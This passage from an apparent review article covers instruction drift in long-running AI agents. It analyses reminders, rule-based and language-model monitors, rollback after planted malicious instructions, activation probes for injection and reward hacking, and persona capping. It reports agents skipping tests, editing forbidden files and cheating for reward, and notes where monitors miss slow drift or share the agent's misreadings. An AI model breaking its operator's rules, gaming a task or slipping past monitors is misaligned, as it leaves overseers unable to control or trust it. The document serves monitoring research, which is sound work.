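The evidence for an equilibrium comes from a regression of each turn's change on the current divergence, $D_{t+1}-D_t=a+bD_t$. A negative $b$ is supposed to indicate a force pulling divergence back toward an equilibrium at $-a/b$. By this estimate, reminders lowered the equilibrium from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B version. The paper nevertheless describes the shift as consistently downward.

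A negative slope isn't good evidence of a restoring force. If each turn's divergence were an independent random number around a fixed average, an unusually high value would still tend to precede a lower one, because most values are lower. Regressing the next change on the current divergence would then give a slope of −1 and a correlation of about −0.71. Four of the six slopes in the paper lie between −0.96 and −1.25, and Dongre and colleagues cite correlations below −0.7 as support for their theory. A constant level plus noise fits these results as well as a restoring force does. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, the slope is −2.44. Taken literally, this means that any deviation changes sign and grows by 44% each turn, so the estimated equilibrium would not be stable.

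There is also an error in the published bound,

$$\text{distance from equilibrium at turn } t\;\le\;\lambda^t\times(\text{starting distance})+\frac{\epsilon-\bar\delta}{1-\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the share of a deviation that survives each turn and $\bar\delta$ is the average strength of the reminders. Take $\lambda=0.8$, $\epsilon=1$ and $\bar\delta=2$. The last term is then −5, and the first term shrinks towards zero as the turns pass, so the formula eventually requires a distance to be at most −5. This happens whenever $\bar\delta>\epsilon$, which is the very condition under which the paper expects reminders to lower the equilibrium.

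A strong reminder pushes divergence past the old equilibrium, so it is a mistake to assume that reminders always bring divergence closer to that level. This is easy to correct in the linear case, where a reminder of constant strength $\delta$ on every turn lowers the equilibrium by $\delta/(1-\lambda)$, and divergence ends up within $\epsilon/(1-\lambda)$ of the new level. Regular reminders can therefore lower a stable level of drift in principle. Two reminders in a short conversation can't show whether that happens over 200 steps, especially when the test models date from 2024 and the reference from early 2025.

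### Repeating a rule the model has already broken

*We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026) measured compliance directly, using 28 instructions that a program could check, such as "respond using bullet points" or a ban on a certain word. Each conversation lasted 10, 25 or 50 turns, and only the final reply counted. The researchers stated the instruction either in the first message alone or in every user message, including the last. They also rewrote the model's earlier replies so that all of them violated the instruction or all of them followed it. The figures below are average compliance across the three lengths.

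| Model | Earlier replies broke the rule: stated once → every turn | Earlier replies followed it: stated once → every turn |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 14% → 11% | 66% → 64% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 48% → 51% | 70% → 74% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21% → 34% | 68% → 85% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% → 53% | 81% → 90% |

Repeating the rule helped three of the four models, but whether earlier replies had followed it usually mattered more. With the rule stated once, Llama 3 70B complied 46 percentage points more often after replies that followed the rule (a good history) than after replies that broke it (a bad history). Repeating the rule every turn added 18 points after a bad history and 9 after a good one. In the 50-turn conversations with a bad history, the model complied only 31% of the time, even though the message it was answering contained the rule. It complied 59% of the time when the rule had never been stated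 but all its earlier replies followed it. Imitation of earlier replies can explain that difference, but distance from the instruction can't.

These results favour reminding an agent early, before it has built up many examples of breaking the rule. On the shop task, a reminder at step 75 comes 11 steps after the first skipped test, when most of the record still consists of edits followed by tests. By step 150 the record is much worse. The artificial histories exaggerate the problem, though, because few real agents break a rule 49 times in a row. The conversations were also short, with even the 50-turn ones averaging under 5,000 tokens, and the models are old.

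Robinette and colleagues also tested corrections made after a lapse. They inserted one reply that broke the rule into an otherwise compliant conversation, five turns before the end, and repeated the rule in the next user message whenever a reply failed to comply. Average compliance rose from 46% to 78% for Gemma 2 27B, but only by 4 to 7 points for the other three models. Rewriting the bad reply in the history, without restating the rule, raised Gemma 2 27B's compliance only to 52%, so imitation of that reply does not fully explain the model's lapses. Replacing the conversation with a summary followed by the rule, which resembles a restart, raised Gemma 2 27B's compliance to 79% but slightly lowered compliance for both Llama models. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 79%" comes from changing how the model computes attention, not from reminders.

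The experiments with corrections at every turn used different histories from those with corrections after a lapse, so their results don't show which timing is better. Determining that requires a direct comparison, such as those between static and adaptive reminders for simulated personas.

### Longer runs and agents with tools

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested an every-step reminder over a much longer run. A model had to keep a counter correct for 200 steps while a block of irrelevant text preceded every message. With an exact reminder of the counter's state at each step, it made no errors in any run. With only a single correction, four of 15 runs stayed correct to the end, four recovered and then relapsed, one recovered briefly, five never recovered, and one went wrong too late to tell.

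This kind of reminder gives the model the current facts, so the harness must already have them. That is feasible for a list of locked files or the number of edits since the last test run. It is harder for an instruction like "keep the changes small", where the harness can only repeat the rule and the model has to judge whether it has complied.

Fan and colleagues come closest to testing reminders on real coding tasks. They removed the plan from some agents, along with the tool for updating it, the instructions for using it and the copy that otherwise appeared at every step. Having the plan raised the success rate of weaker models, because the agents kept going long enough to attempt an edit. It changed the success rate of stronger models very little but lowered their cost, mainly by cutting redundant checks after edits. Because the parts of the planning system were removed together, the results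 don't show what the repeated copy does by itself. The experiment also measured task completion rather than obedience to rules, so an agent could solve every task while editing files that the user had told it to leave alone.

### Do repeated reminders lose their effect?

In Robinette and colleagues' tests of Llama 3 70B, repeating a rule every turn kept most of its benefit as conversations got longer, even though overall compliance fell. After a bad history, compliance with a rule stated every turn was 76% at 10 turns, 53% at 25 and 31% at 50. With the rule stated only once, it was 59%, 31% and 16%. Repetition therefore added 17, 22 and 15 points at the three lengths. These gains don't shrink steadily as the conversation gets longer, as they should if the model simply learned to ignore repeated text.

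The evidence that reminders can distract is clearer. Robinette and colleagues' most elaborate correction explained the lapse, gave a corrected version of the reply and repeated the rule. On Gemma 7B, it reduced compliance with security and alignment rules from 61% to 44% in 10-turn conversations. Many of those rules banned particular words, and the corrections repeatedly showed the model those words.

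Too much emphasis on an instruction can also make the model write about the instruction itself. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, the attention boost raised the share of long single replies that discussed the instruction in their second half from 19% to between 56% and 69%. That experiment forced the model to continue after its story had ended, so it had extra space to fill. In the eight-turn conversations, where replies ended naturally, the extra mentions occurred mainly in the first reply.

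### What a reminder costs

Suppose the harness of the shop agent inserts a 2,000-token specification every 10 steps. Over 200 steps it inserts 20 copies, or 40,000 tokens. If every copy stays in the conversation, the model also reads it again at each later step. The copy from step 10 is reread 190 times, the copy from step 20 is reread 180 times, and so on, for a total of

$$2{,}000\sum_{k=1}^{20}(200-10k)=3{,}800{,}000\text{ tokens}.$$

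Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens, so rereading the reminders costs about $30. The agent's own conversation, at 1,500 new tokens per step and without compaction, comes to about 30 million tokens, or $244, so the reminders add roughly an eighth to the bill. Providers usually charge much less for cached text. If the cached price were a tenth of the normal one, rereading the reminders would cost about $3. The reminders would still take up 40,000 tokens of the context window and could trigger the next compaction sooner.

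A temporary reminder avoids the rereading altogether, and a short one makes even permanent copies cheap.

| Reminder | Tokens inserted over 200 steps | Tokens reread if every copy stays |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens, every 10 steps | 40,000 | 3.8 million |
| 2,000 tokens, every step | 400,000 | 39.8 million |
| 30 tokens, every 10 steps | 600 | 57,000 |
| 30 tokens, every step | 6,000 | 597,000 |

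Vectara recommends a reminder of about 30 tokens and suggests that a 300-token reminder probably belongs in the system prompt. Thirty tokens are enough for "run the tests after every edit; never touch `migrations/`", but not for a long specification, so the operator has to guess which rules the agent is most likely to forget.

A temporary reminder is gone from the prompt at the next step, but the actions it led to remain. If the shop agent runs its tests because of a reminder at step 70, the run stays in the conversation as an example to follow. The effect of good histories in the experiments by Robinette and colleagues suggests that this example could make later compliance more likely, even without a permanent copy of the reminder. The benefit would be smaller for the folder rule, because following it leaves no such example.

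## How can drift be detected from what the agent writes and does?

A state-triggered correction needs evidence that the agent has strayed, while a scheduled reminder needs only a counter. The easiest source of this evidence is the trajectory, which the harness already records. A monitor can check the trajectory against fixed rules, or a second language model can judge it. Fixed rules are predictable and take little compute, but they don't reflect what the agent is trying to do. A model judge can take this into account, though it uses more compute and its errors are harder to predict.

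### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is a condition that ordinary code can test, such as three edits since the last test run, the same call with the same arguments three times in a row, or a final answer while the to-do list still has open items. The check takes almost no time and needs no model call, so the harness can run it at every step. A rule also gives the same result for the same input, and an operator can trace a false alarm to the exact condition that caused it.

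Rules miss drift when the agent's actions look normal. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent 300 bug-fixing tasks and ran it with LivePlan, a rule-based monitor that checks for ten kinds of drift (*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, 2026). The agent failed 152 tasks, and in 35 of those no rule fired. In those 35 runs, the agent had changed the wrong part of the code, written a faulty fix or fixed only part of the problem, all through ordinary reading and editing. A failed task isn't necessarily drift, but an agent that interprets "keep the changes small" too loosely would leave a similar record of actions.

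Rules can also fire on harmless behaviour. Five identical calls in a row may mean the agent is stuck, or it may be waiting for a server to start. Rules about edits are harder to write for an agent that works through a shell, because many different commands can change the same file.

### How OpenDev times its reminders

The eight detectors in OpenDev, Bui's coding agent, run in the gap between one step's result and the next call to the model. Which ones run depends on what the model has just returned. If it returned text without a tool call, it is about to stop. The harness then looks for a failed tool call that the agent never retried, for open items on the to-do list, and for an empty closing message. If the model did call a tool, the harness waits for the result and checks four other things:

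- The user has approved a plan and the agent has not started on it.
- The to-do list is complete but the agent is still working.
- The agent is retrying a call that the user refused.
- The agent has made five or more reads in a row.

The eighth detector fires when a sub-agent has returned results that the main agent hasn't used.

Suppose the shop agent has listed twelve files to convert, has finished ten, and writes that the job is complete. The to-do detector fires, and the harness looks up the matching reminder in a text file, fills in the names of the two unfinished files, checks that it hasn't already used this reminder too often, and adds it as the last message in the conversation. It then calls the model again instead of ending the run.

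Bui chose this moment for the reminder because it is then the most recent thing in the prompt and concerns the model's next choice. In sessions of more than 15 tool calls, Bui consistently saw agents neglect their instructions.

Each reminder also needs a role, the label that marks a message as, for example, the operator's instructions ("system") or what the person types ("user"). Bui puts reminders in the user role, reasoning that after 40 turns another system message blends into the instructions the model is already neglecting, while a user message looks new and in need of a response. Bui reports "noticeably higher compliance" with the user role in early experiments, but the same paper describes inserting advice about failed tool calls as a system message, so the practice may not be uniform.

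The harness caps its reminders so that they don't repeat forever. It sends the to-do reminder at most twice and the advice on a failed tool call at most three times. The reminders about an approved plan, a completed list and a missing closing summary each appear only once. Before Bui added these limits, the agent sometimes got stuck responding to the reminder. Once a cap is reached, the harness accepts the agent's decision. This limits the damage from a false alarm, but an agent that ignores both to-do reminders can stop with its list unfinished.

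All of this comes from Bui's experience. Bui writes that the system works "measurably better" with reminders but gives no measurements of their effect, such as a comparison of runs with and without them or a false-alarm rate. None of the eight detectors checks for Bui's main example of drift, an agent that stops running tests after its edits. The detectors cover common failings of coding agents, not a particular user's rules, so neither lapse on the shop task would trigger a reminder unless the operator wrote a new detector for it.

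### Language-model judges

A judge receives the specification, some or all of the trajectory, and a question such as "Has the agent broken any of these rules?" It can apply instructions that are too vague to check with code. On the shop task, it could recognize that `make check` runs the tests, or that renaming a function in two files is one change.

How well a judge performs depends heavily on what it reads and what it is asked. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk where the right actions were known exactly, then inserted single faults into correct runs. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge that read only the request and the reply still flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type, but it could not have detected the faults because the text it read was the same as in the correct runs.

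Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the judge's flag rate on the correct originals from its flag rate on the faulty versions. When the same model read every step and was told to check each one, the difference was 1.00, because it flagged every fault of these four types and none of 100 correct runs. When it read every step but was asked only about the reply, the difference fell to 0.69. An operator who wants a judge to enforce the folder rule should therefore ask it about the folder, not about whether the work looks good. Real trajectories are much messier than those from this support desk, so the perfect score is unlikely to carry over.

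Identifying the step where a run went wrong is harder for a judge. In *CatchBench* (2026), eleven models each read 126 failed runs and named the decisive mistake. Eight of them chose the same step as the human labellers in 33% to 45% of runs, although the runs averaged fewer than nine steps.

Human labels may themselves point to the wrong place. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, replaced them with a measurement. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent, restarted the agent repeatedly from points along each run, and counted how often it went on to succeed. This estimates

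$$V(h_t)=\Pr(\text{success}\mid h_t),$$

the agent's chance of solving the task, within the steps it has left, after the history $h_t$ of its first $t$ steps. The agent loses the task where $V$ falls. Four judges gave 188 answers about these runs, and only 7 named the step with the largest fall. At 64 of the 95 distinct steps that they picked and the researchers tested, $V$ didn't fall at all.

The standard is harsh, since simulations suggest that even the full set of restarts finds the exact step only 28% of the time. The results on successful runs are more worrying for anyone who wants to use a judge to trigger corrections. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, and in all 10 when the runs came from a weaker agent. The older GPT-5.5 and o3 reported one in only 3 or 4 of 10, but they also found no mistake in about a quarter of the failed runs. Some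 of the reports on successful runs may be right, because an agent can make a mistake and then recover. But a harness that acted on all of them would interrupt most of the runs that were going to succeed anyway. These judges read finished runs and had to find the first mistake, so a judge that checks a live run against a stated rule might do better.

The cost of a judge depends on how often it runs and how much it reads. Suppose a judge checks the shop agent every 5 steps. If it reads only the latest 5 steps, it processes 300,000 tokens over the run, which costs about $2.40 at the $8 per million tokens used earlier. If it rereads the whole trajectory each time, it processes about 6.2 million tokens, which costs about $49, a fifth of what the agent's own conversation costs without caching.

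Good advice can offset some of the judge's token use by shortening the run. Wang and colleagues found that an agent working alone used 1.42 million tokens per task. Adding a judge every three steps raised the combined total to 2.38 million, but a judge every seven steps lowered it to 1.33 million. LivePlan, which calls a model only after a rule fires, made 2.2 model calls per task, compared with 20.8 for the judge that ran every three steps.

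Combining cheap checks with a judge is a common way to save money. *AgentTether* (2026) describes a monitor that uses rules to find loops and also scores how far the meaning of each action is from the agent's current aim. It applies the strictest threshold to destructive actions and the loosest to reading, and a language model has to confirm the high-risk cases. To avoid reacting to one exploratory step, the monitor also averages recent scores, giving the newest ones the most weight. An average of this kind has the form

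$$m_t=\alpha s_t+(1-\alpha)m_{t-1},$$

where $s_t$ is the latest score and $\alpha$ is its weight. Take $\alpha=0.3$, a threshold of 0.5 and an average that has settled at 0.2. One odd step that scores 0.9 raises the average to 0.41, which is too low to trigger anything. A second one raises it to 0.56, and the monitor fires. The averaging filters out isolated false alarms at the price of a step's delay, but it would also filter out an isolated breach such as the edit at step 140. Breaches like that need a check of their own.

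### Wink: an observer in everyday use

Meta has tested judge-triggered corrections on agents used by its own developers. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) begins with runs that developers had marked with a "dislike" and sorts the problems into three classes. Specification drift means that the agent doesn't follow its instructions or makes changes that nobody requested. Reasoning problems are mainly loops, in which the agent repeats itself without progress. Tool call failures are repeated calls with wrong arguments or to tools that don't exist.

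The researchers then ran model classifiers over about 43,000 runs from five weeks of ordinary use and found at least one of these problems in 29%. The agent failed to follow instructions in 16% of runs, made unrequested changes in 7%, had repeated tool failures in 14% and got into loops in 5%. Some runs had more than one problem. The researchers required the classifiers to have at least 80% precision, so some of these cases will be false positives. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 failed to follow instructions less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13% of runs against 19%) but got into loops more often.

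Wink checks on a schedule but corrects the agent only when it detects a problem. Every $k$ steps, the harness sends the trajectory so far to an observer, a language model that checks it for the three classes of problem. The agent keeps working in the meantime, so the check doesn't slow it down. After each action, the harness checks whether the observer has responded. If the response reports a problem, the harness inserts advice into the conversation inside special tags, and the developer doesn't see the advice.

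In one case, a developer had asked for a code review with a particular tool in its "thorough" mode, but the agent began collecting and reading the changes by hand. The observer detected this and gave the correct call, which the agent then ran. Because the agent does not wait for the observer, advice can arrive late, and Nanda and colleagues found that the agent had sometimes already recovered without it.

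The evaluation of Wink's advice covered 10,554 runs in which Wink had intervened. Another language model read each run up to 15 steps past the intervention. It counted the agent as recovered if the same problem had stopped and the agent was clearly making progress.

| Class of problem | Recovered, runs with one intervention | Recovered, runs with several |
|---|---|---|
| Specification drift | 87.8% | 78.5% |
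| Reasoning problems | 94.3% | 73.8% |
| Tool call failures | 91.6% | 87.9% |
| All | 90.9% | 79.1% |

The researchers checked tens of these verdicts by hand and estimated the judge's precision at 85.7%, meaning that about one in seven of its "recovered" verdicts was wrong. If that rate held across all the verdicts, about 78% of the single-intervention cases would be genuine recoveries, plus any that the judge had wrongly rejected.

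Even with a perfect judge, these figures wouldn't measure how much the advice helped, because every run in the table received it. Some agents would have recovered anyway. A false alarm also tends to count as a success, since an agent that had no problem will still have none 15 steps later. If 200 of 1,000 flagged runs were false alarms and another 400 would have recovered unaided, the recovery rate would be 60% even if Wink did nothing.

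Splitting the runs by number of interventions adds another bias. If the first advice fails, the observer will probably detect the problem again and intervene a second time, which moves the run out of the single-intervention group. The 90.9% therefore comes from a group that excludes many of the runs in which the first advice failed.

In a separate experiment with a comparison group, Wink's observer checked two random sets of runs every 5 steps, but the harness passed its advice to the agent in only one set. The observer reported a problem in 15.1% of checks where the agent got advice and 18.6% where it didn't, a relative reduction of about a fifth. The statistical test treated the roughly 8,000 checks as independent, although they came from only 1,470 runs, so the reported p-value of 0.00003 overstates the certainty of the result.

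The best evidence is a 15-day A/B test in which Meta turned Wink on for half of its live traffic. With Wink on, 5.07% of tool calls failed, compared with 5.29% with it off, a relative fall of 4.2%. Tokens per session fell by 5.3%, and the number of times an engineer had to step in fell by 4.2%. Sessions also took 4.3% less time, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

These effects are much smaller than "90% recovery" suggests, partly because they average over all sessions, including the majority in which the agent had no problem. They are also more believable, because the random split makes unaided recoveries equally common in both halves, and any harm from false alarms counts against Wink. The test didn't directly measure how well agents kept to their instructions; the closest measure is how often engineers stepped in. It also had no group that got reminders on a fixed schedule,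 so it supports correcting agents over leaving them alone but can't show that the trigger was necessary.

The researchers read a sample of the runs that didn't recover. The most common reason was that the agent had ignored the advice (37%), and in another 22% it had stopped too early. Corrections for specification drift could also lead the agent to end its turn and ask the user what to do, which is often the right response to an unclear instruction but gives the user more work.

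### Using severity to decide what to do

A process reward model evaluates an agent's individual steps instead of its final result. SWE-PRM, introduced in *When Agents Go Astray* (Gandhi, Tsay and colleagues, 2025), uses one to advise a coding agent at fixed intervals. According to Nanda and colleagues, SWE-PRM uses a list of common inefficiencies such as redundant exploration, loops and failure to stop.

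*FLARE* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses every step and lets the severity of the diagnosis decide what happens next. The monitor is a small model with 4 billion parameters. It labels each completed step "safe", "trivial" or "critical", names the type of error and explains it. Meanwhile, the agent is already proposing its next step. If $\hat s_t$ is that proposal and $z_{t-1}$ is the label of the step before, the agent's actual next step is

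$$s_t=\begin{cases}\hat s_t & \text{if } z_{t-1}\text{ is safe or trivial,}\\ \text{a new step written with the diagnosis in view} & \text{if } z_{t-1}\text{ is critical.}\end{cases}$$

The harness discards a proposal before it takes effect, but it doesn't undo the faulty step that caused the alarm. On the shop task, the monitor would diagnose the edit to the script while the agent was proposing step 141. By then the script would already have changed, and at best the agent would use step 141 to restore it.

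To produce some of the training data for the "critical" label, the developers inserted errors into successful runs, let the agent continue several times from each error, and applied the label if it rarely recovered. This definition suits a trigger because it reserves the strongest response for mistakes the agent is unlikely to fix by itself. For failed runs, another model was given the correct solution and traced the failure back to its source. The developers then rewrote its explanations to use only what was known at the time, since a live monitor has no access to the outcome.

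In the main test, the agents retried tasks they had failed once. They solved 14.1% with the monitor and 7.8% without it. Among tasks they had solved the first time, they succeeded again in 88.4% of monitored runs, compared with 75.0% of ordinary reruns. So the interventions don't seem to have done much harm to runs that were likely to succeed.

*FLARE*'s claim of a fivefold reduction in tokens is weaker. It compares one monitored run with six runs, the original failure plus five retries. Monitored agents wrote more tokens per run on average, about 12,500 compared with about 11,100 for unmonitored agents. The count also leaves out what the monitor read and wrote, and what the agent read.

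Human experts and a stronger model audited 608 of the diagnoses and found that 14 of the 163 "critical" labels (8.6%) were false. The monitor helped most with missing tests, where the agents then repaired 30% of the failures. It was less effective against severe goal drift. This is plausible because an instruction to run the tests is easy to follow, while an agent that has misunderstood its whole task needs more than one rewritten step.

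### Looking backwards for the start of drift

The step at which a monitor fires is often not the step at which drift began, and a harness that wants to undo the drift has to find the earlier point. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, do this with a small model that plays five roles in turn. An outside detector has to raise the alarm and supply a suspected starting point. From there, the procedure runs as follows:

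1. The model reads one step and decides whether it serves the task.
2. If not, the model lists what the agent changed in that step, such as messages sent or records deleted.
3. For any change, it identifies the applications involved, so that the harness can fetch their documentation.
4. It uses the documentation to sort the changes into those that can be reversed and those that can't.
5. The harness moves back one step and repeats the process until it finds several acceptable steps in a row. The model then makes a final decision.

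If the agent only read things while it was drifting, the harness returns the conversation to a point before the drift. If the agent changed anything, the system calls a person, because restoring the conversation doesn't undo those changes. The report to that person includes the model's judgement about which changes can be reversed, but the system doesn't yet reverse any of them itself.

The researchers tested this on 40 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications such as email and payments. They caused drift by planting a malicious instruction in the agent's history. The agent achieved 35.3% of its goals without drift, none with drift and no recovery, and 27.5% with drift and the trained recovery model. If the malicious text stayed where the agent would read it again, the recovery model had to write a warning for the agent as well as go back. In that setting, an agent running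 GPT-4o recovered to 35.0%, compared with 42.5% without drift, but one running the weaker GPT-4o-mini reached only 7.5%, compared with 20.0% without drift.

The method suits a sudden hijacking better than a slow decline. It assumes that every step after the start of drift is off course, whereas the shop agent skips a test at step 64 and runs one at step 67. Searching backwards from step 150, the model would find a few acceptable steps in a row and stop long before it reached the first lapse. Since most useful steps in a coding task change a file, the system would usually call the user.

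### Shared misreadings and slow drift

A judge can make the same mistake as the agent because it reads much of the same text. At step 140, the shop agent might explain that a script in `migrations/` is making the test fail and that it must correct the script to finish the job. The edit does serve the task, so a judge asked whether it does could well agree with the agent. Malicious text is a more serious version of the same problem. El Hamraoui and colleagues warn that if the content that misled the agent also misleads the recovery model, the whole procedure fails.

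Operators can reduce the risk by showing the judge only the specification and the agent's actions, not its explanations, but the judge then lacks the information to tell whether the agent is stuck or waiting for a server. A second judge helps only if it makes different errors. In the study by Shen and colleagues, the two GPT-6 judges gave the same answer on 52 of 57 runs, so agreement between them adds little, whereas GPT-5.5 and o3 agreed on only 21.

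Slow drift is also hard to detect because there may be no single bad step to find. Shen and colleagues measured how concentrated each failure was by dividing the largest single fall in the chance of success by the sum of all the falls. They called a failure a "cliff" if one step accounted for at least half of the loss, and "erosion" otherwise. Of the 47 failures, 30 were erosion.

Even where one step mattered most, it rarely looked like a mistake. Four-fifths of these steps only read something, and in 35 of the 47 runs the step came at or before the agent's first edit. The judges chose edits far more often, probably because a wrong idea shows in the text only when the agent acts on it. In these runs the agent failed to solve a task rather than breaking a rule, but a gradual loosening of standards would be hard to detect for the same reason.

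A judge that reads only the newest steps is especially likely to miss such a decline. In *Cadence*, Wang and colleagues use a judge that examines the steps since its last check. On the shop task, it might find a single skipped test each time, with a reasonable excuse, and let it pass. Wink's observer reads the whole trajectory, so it can detect a trend, but each check takes more compute than the last.

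An option that takes less compute is for the harness to keep a running statistic, such as the share of the last 30 edits that the agent tested, and give it to the judge along with the recent steps. For "keep the changes small", the harness could supply all changes since the start of the run instead of only the latest edit. The operator has to decide in advance what to track, so this works only for kinds of drift that somebody has thought of.

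## How can drift be detected and corrected from the model's internal activity?

Fixed rules and judges can only find drift that shows in the trajectory. A monitor that can read a language model's internal activity as it writes may find signs of drift before the agent acts, or signs that never appear in the text. The same access also makes it possible to correct drift by changing the model's internal state, without adding anything to the prompt.

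### How a probe works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. After each layer, every token has an activation, a list of numbers that represents what the model has computed so far about that token and the text before it. In Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, the list has 8,192 numbers. Many properties of a text correspond roughly to a direction in the space of possible activations, and activations tend to lie further along that direction when the property is present. A linear probe is trained to find one such direction.

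Suppose the operator of the shop agent wants a probe for skipped tests. The operator collects activations from one layer at moments when the agent was about to move on without testing (label 1) and when it was about to test (label 0). A standard fitting method, logistic regression, then finds the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that best separate the two groups. For a new activation $h$, the score is

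$$s=w\cdot h+b,\qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},$$

where $\sigma$ converts the score into a number between 0 and 1. With only three numbers per activation, take $w=(2,-1,0.5)$ and $b=-1$. The activation $(1.2,\,0.4,\,0.8)$ scores $2.4-0.4+0.4-1=1.4$, which converts to 0.80. The activation $(0.3,\,0.9,\,0.2)$ scores −1.2, which converts to 0.23. With a threshold of 0.7, the probe fires on the first activation and stays silent on the second.

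The operator should set the threshold on examples not used in fitting, and the right value depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed detection. For a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because attacks are rare.

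A probe adds little computation because it reads activations the model already computes. In a model the size of Llama 3.3 70B, scoring one token takes about 8,000 multiplications, while the model itself uses roughly 70 billion, so the probe can run on every token. The score is also available while the model is still writing a tool call. At step 140 of the shop task, a working probe could signal drift before the harness executes the edit to `migrations/`.

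The drawback of probes is that they need the model's activations, and a harness that calls a commercial model over the internet receives only text. Only the provider, or someone running an open model, can use a probe. The operator of the shop agent would need the provider to build the probe and pass on its score.

### Detecting instructions from outside

An early use of probes on drift dealt with hijacking. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, wanted to know when a document that a model reads, such as a search result, contains an instruction that diverts the model from the user's task. They recorded the last token's activation after the model had read only the user's request, recorded it again after the model had also read the document, and subtracted:

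$$\Delta=h_{\text{request + document}}-h_{\text{request}}.$$

A linear probe on the activation difference $\Delta$ separated clean documents from poisoned ones. Taking the difference removes much of what is specific to the request, so one probe can work across many tasks.

The accuracy measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing gives 0.5. On six open models of the time, a probe on the best layer scored at least 0.99, even though the test data included jailbreaks and malicious requests and the training data did not. On a harder private set with longer documents, other languages, code and tool use, the probe's AUC fell to 0.934, while a commercial text classifier trained on similar data scored 0.959. The probe reached 0.989 after retraining on such data.

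To check whether the probe was only detecting a change of subject, the researchers tested poisoned documents whose inserted question was about the document's own topic, and clean documents with the same questions worked naturally into the text ("you may be wondering…"). Probes on early layers did little better than chance at telling these apart, with AUCs of about 0.6, but probes on middle and late layers scored 0.99 or more. This is good evidence that the later layers distinguish an instruction from a mention. Another test in the paper is harder to rely on because its five scores are identical to those printed for a different experiment.

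The probe gave similar readings whether or not the model obeyed the inserted instruction. This is useful for security, because the harness gets a warning even when the attack fails. But using the probe to trigger corrections would cause false alarms, since an agent that notices an inserted instruction and ignores it has not drifted. The method would also miss both lapses on the shop task, where nobody inserted an instruction.

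Later work has looked for other internal signs. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes Attention Tracker, which checks whether the model's attention moves from the original instruction to an injected one. The startup Goodfire built probes for reward hacking, which is getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies the cheating and can be detected in real time. Reward hacking is closer than following an injected instruction to an agent breaking its specification on its own initiative, but it only covers cases where the agent does so by cheating.

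### The Assistant Axis

Developers train chat models to play the character of a helpful, harmless assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that tracks how far the model has moved from that character. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answer 240 questions while playing each of 275 roles, such as a reviewer, a ghost or a jester. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the mean of these averages from the average for the model's ordinary answers. The difference is the Assistant Axis. Activations further along this axis indicate that the model is in a more assistant-like state.

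They then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. When the subject was coding or writing, the projection (the position along the axis) stayed in the assistant's normal range. It fell much lower when an upset user confided in the model or when a user pressed it about its own consciousness. Low projections were correlated with harmful answers on the next turn, at between 0.39 and 0.52, but didn't guarantee them. For example, the roles "angel" and "demon" lay about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

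The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the projection of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in the change since the previous reply. So persona drift in these conversations depended mostly on what the model had just read, and much less on the projection of its earlier replies. A reminder every five turns is poorly suited to such drift. The two influences can't be fully separated, though, because what a user writes at turn 10 depends on the nine turns before it.

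These findings concern the model's manner and character, but an agent can skip tests and edit forbidden files while in an assistant-like state. Coding was one of the subjects that kept the models in that state.

### How activation capping works

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to correct the model. Let $v$ be the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ the lowest projection allowed. Activation capping replaces each activation $h$ with

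$$h-v\cdot\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\;0).$$

If the projection $h\cdot v$ is 7 and $\tau$ is 5, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the projection is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds $2v$ and raises the projection to exactly 5. The correction equals the shortfall and leaves every other direction unchanged. Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so the researchers capped eight adjacent layers of Qwen's 64 and sixteen of Llama's 80.

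They set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-playing data. Most of that data came from models playing other characters, and its 25th percentile is close to the average projection of the model's ordinary answers. If ordinary answers are spread evenly around their average, about half of them fall below the cap. So although capping is conditional, at this setting it probably makes small corrections all the time and large ones only when the persona has moved a long way.

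Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that used role-play to extract them. Without capping, such prompts worked 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a model that gave harmful answers to 80% of them would still do so for roughly 32% with capping. Combined scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall, and a few rose slightly. The researchers tried many combinations of layers and caps and appear to have chosen the best one using these same tests, which would make its results somewhat better than they would be on new tests.

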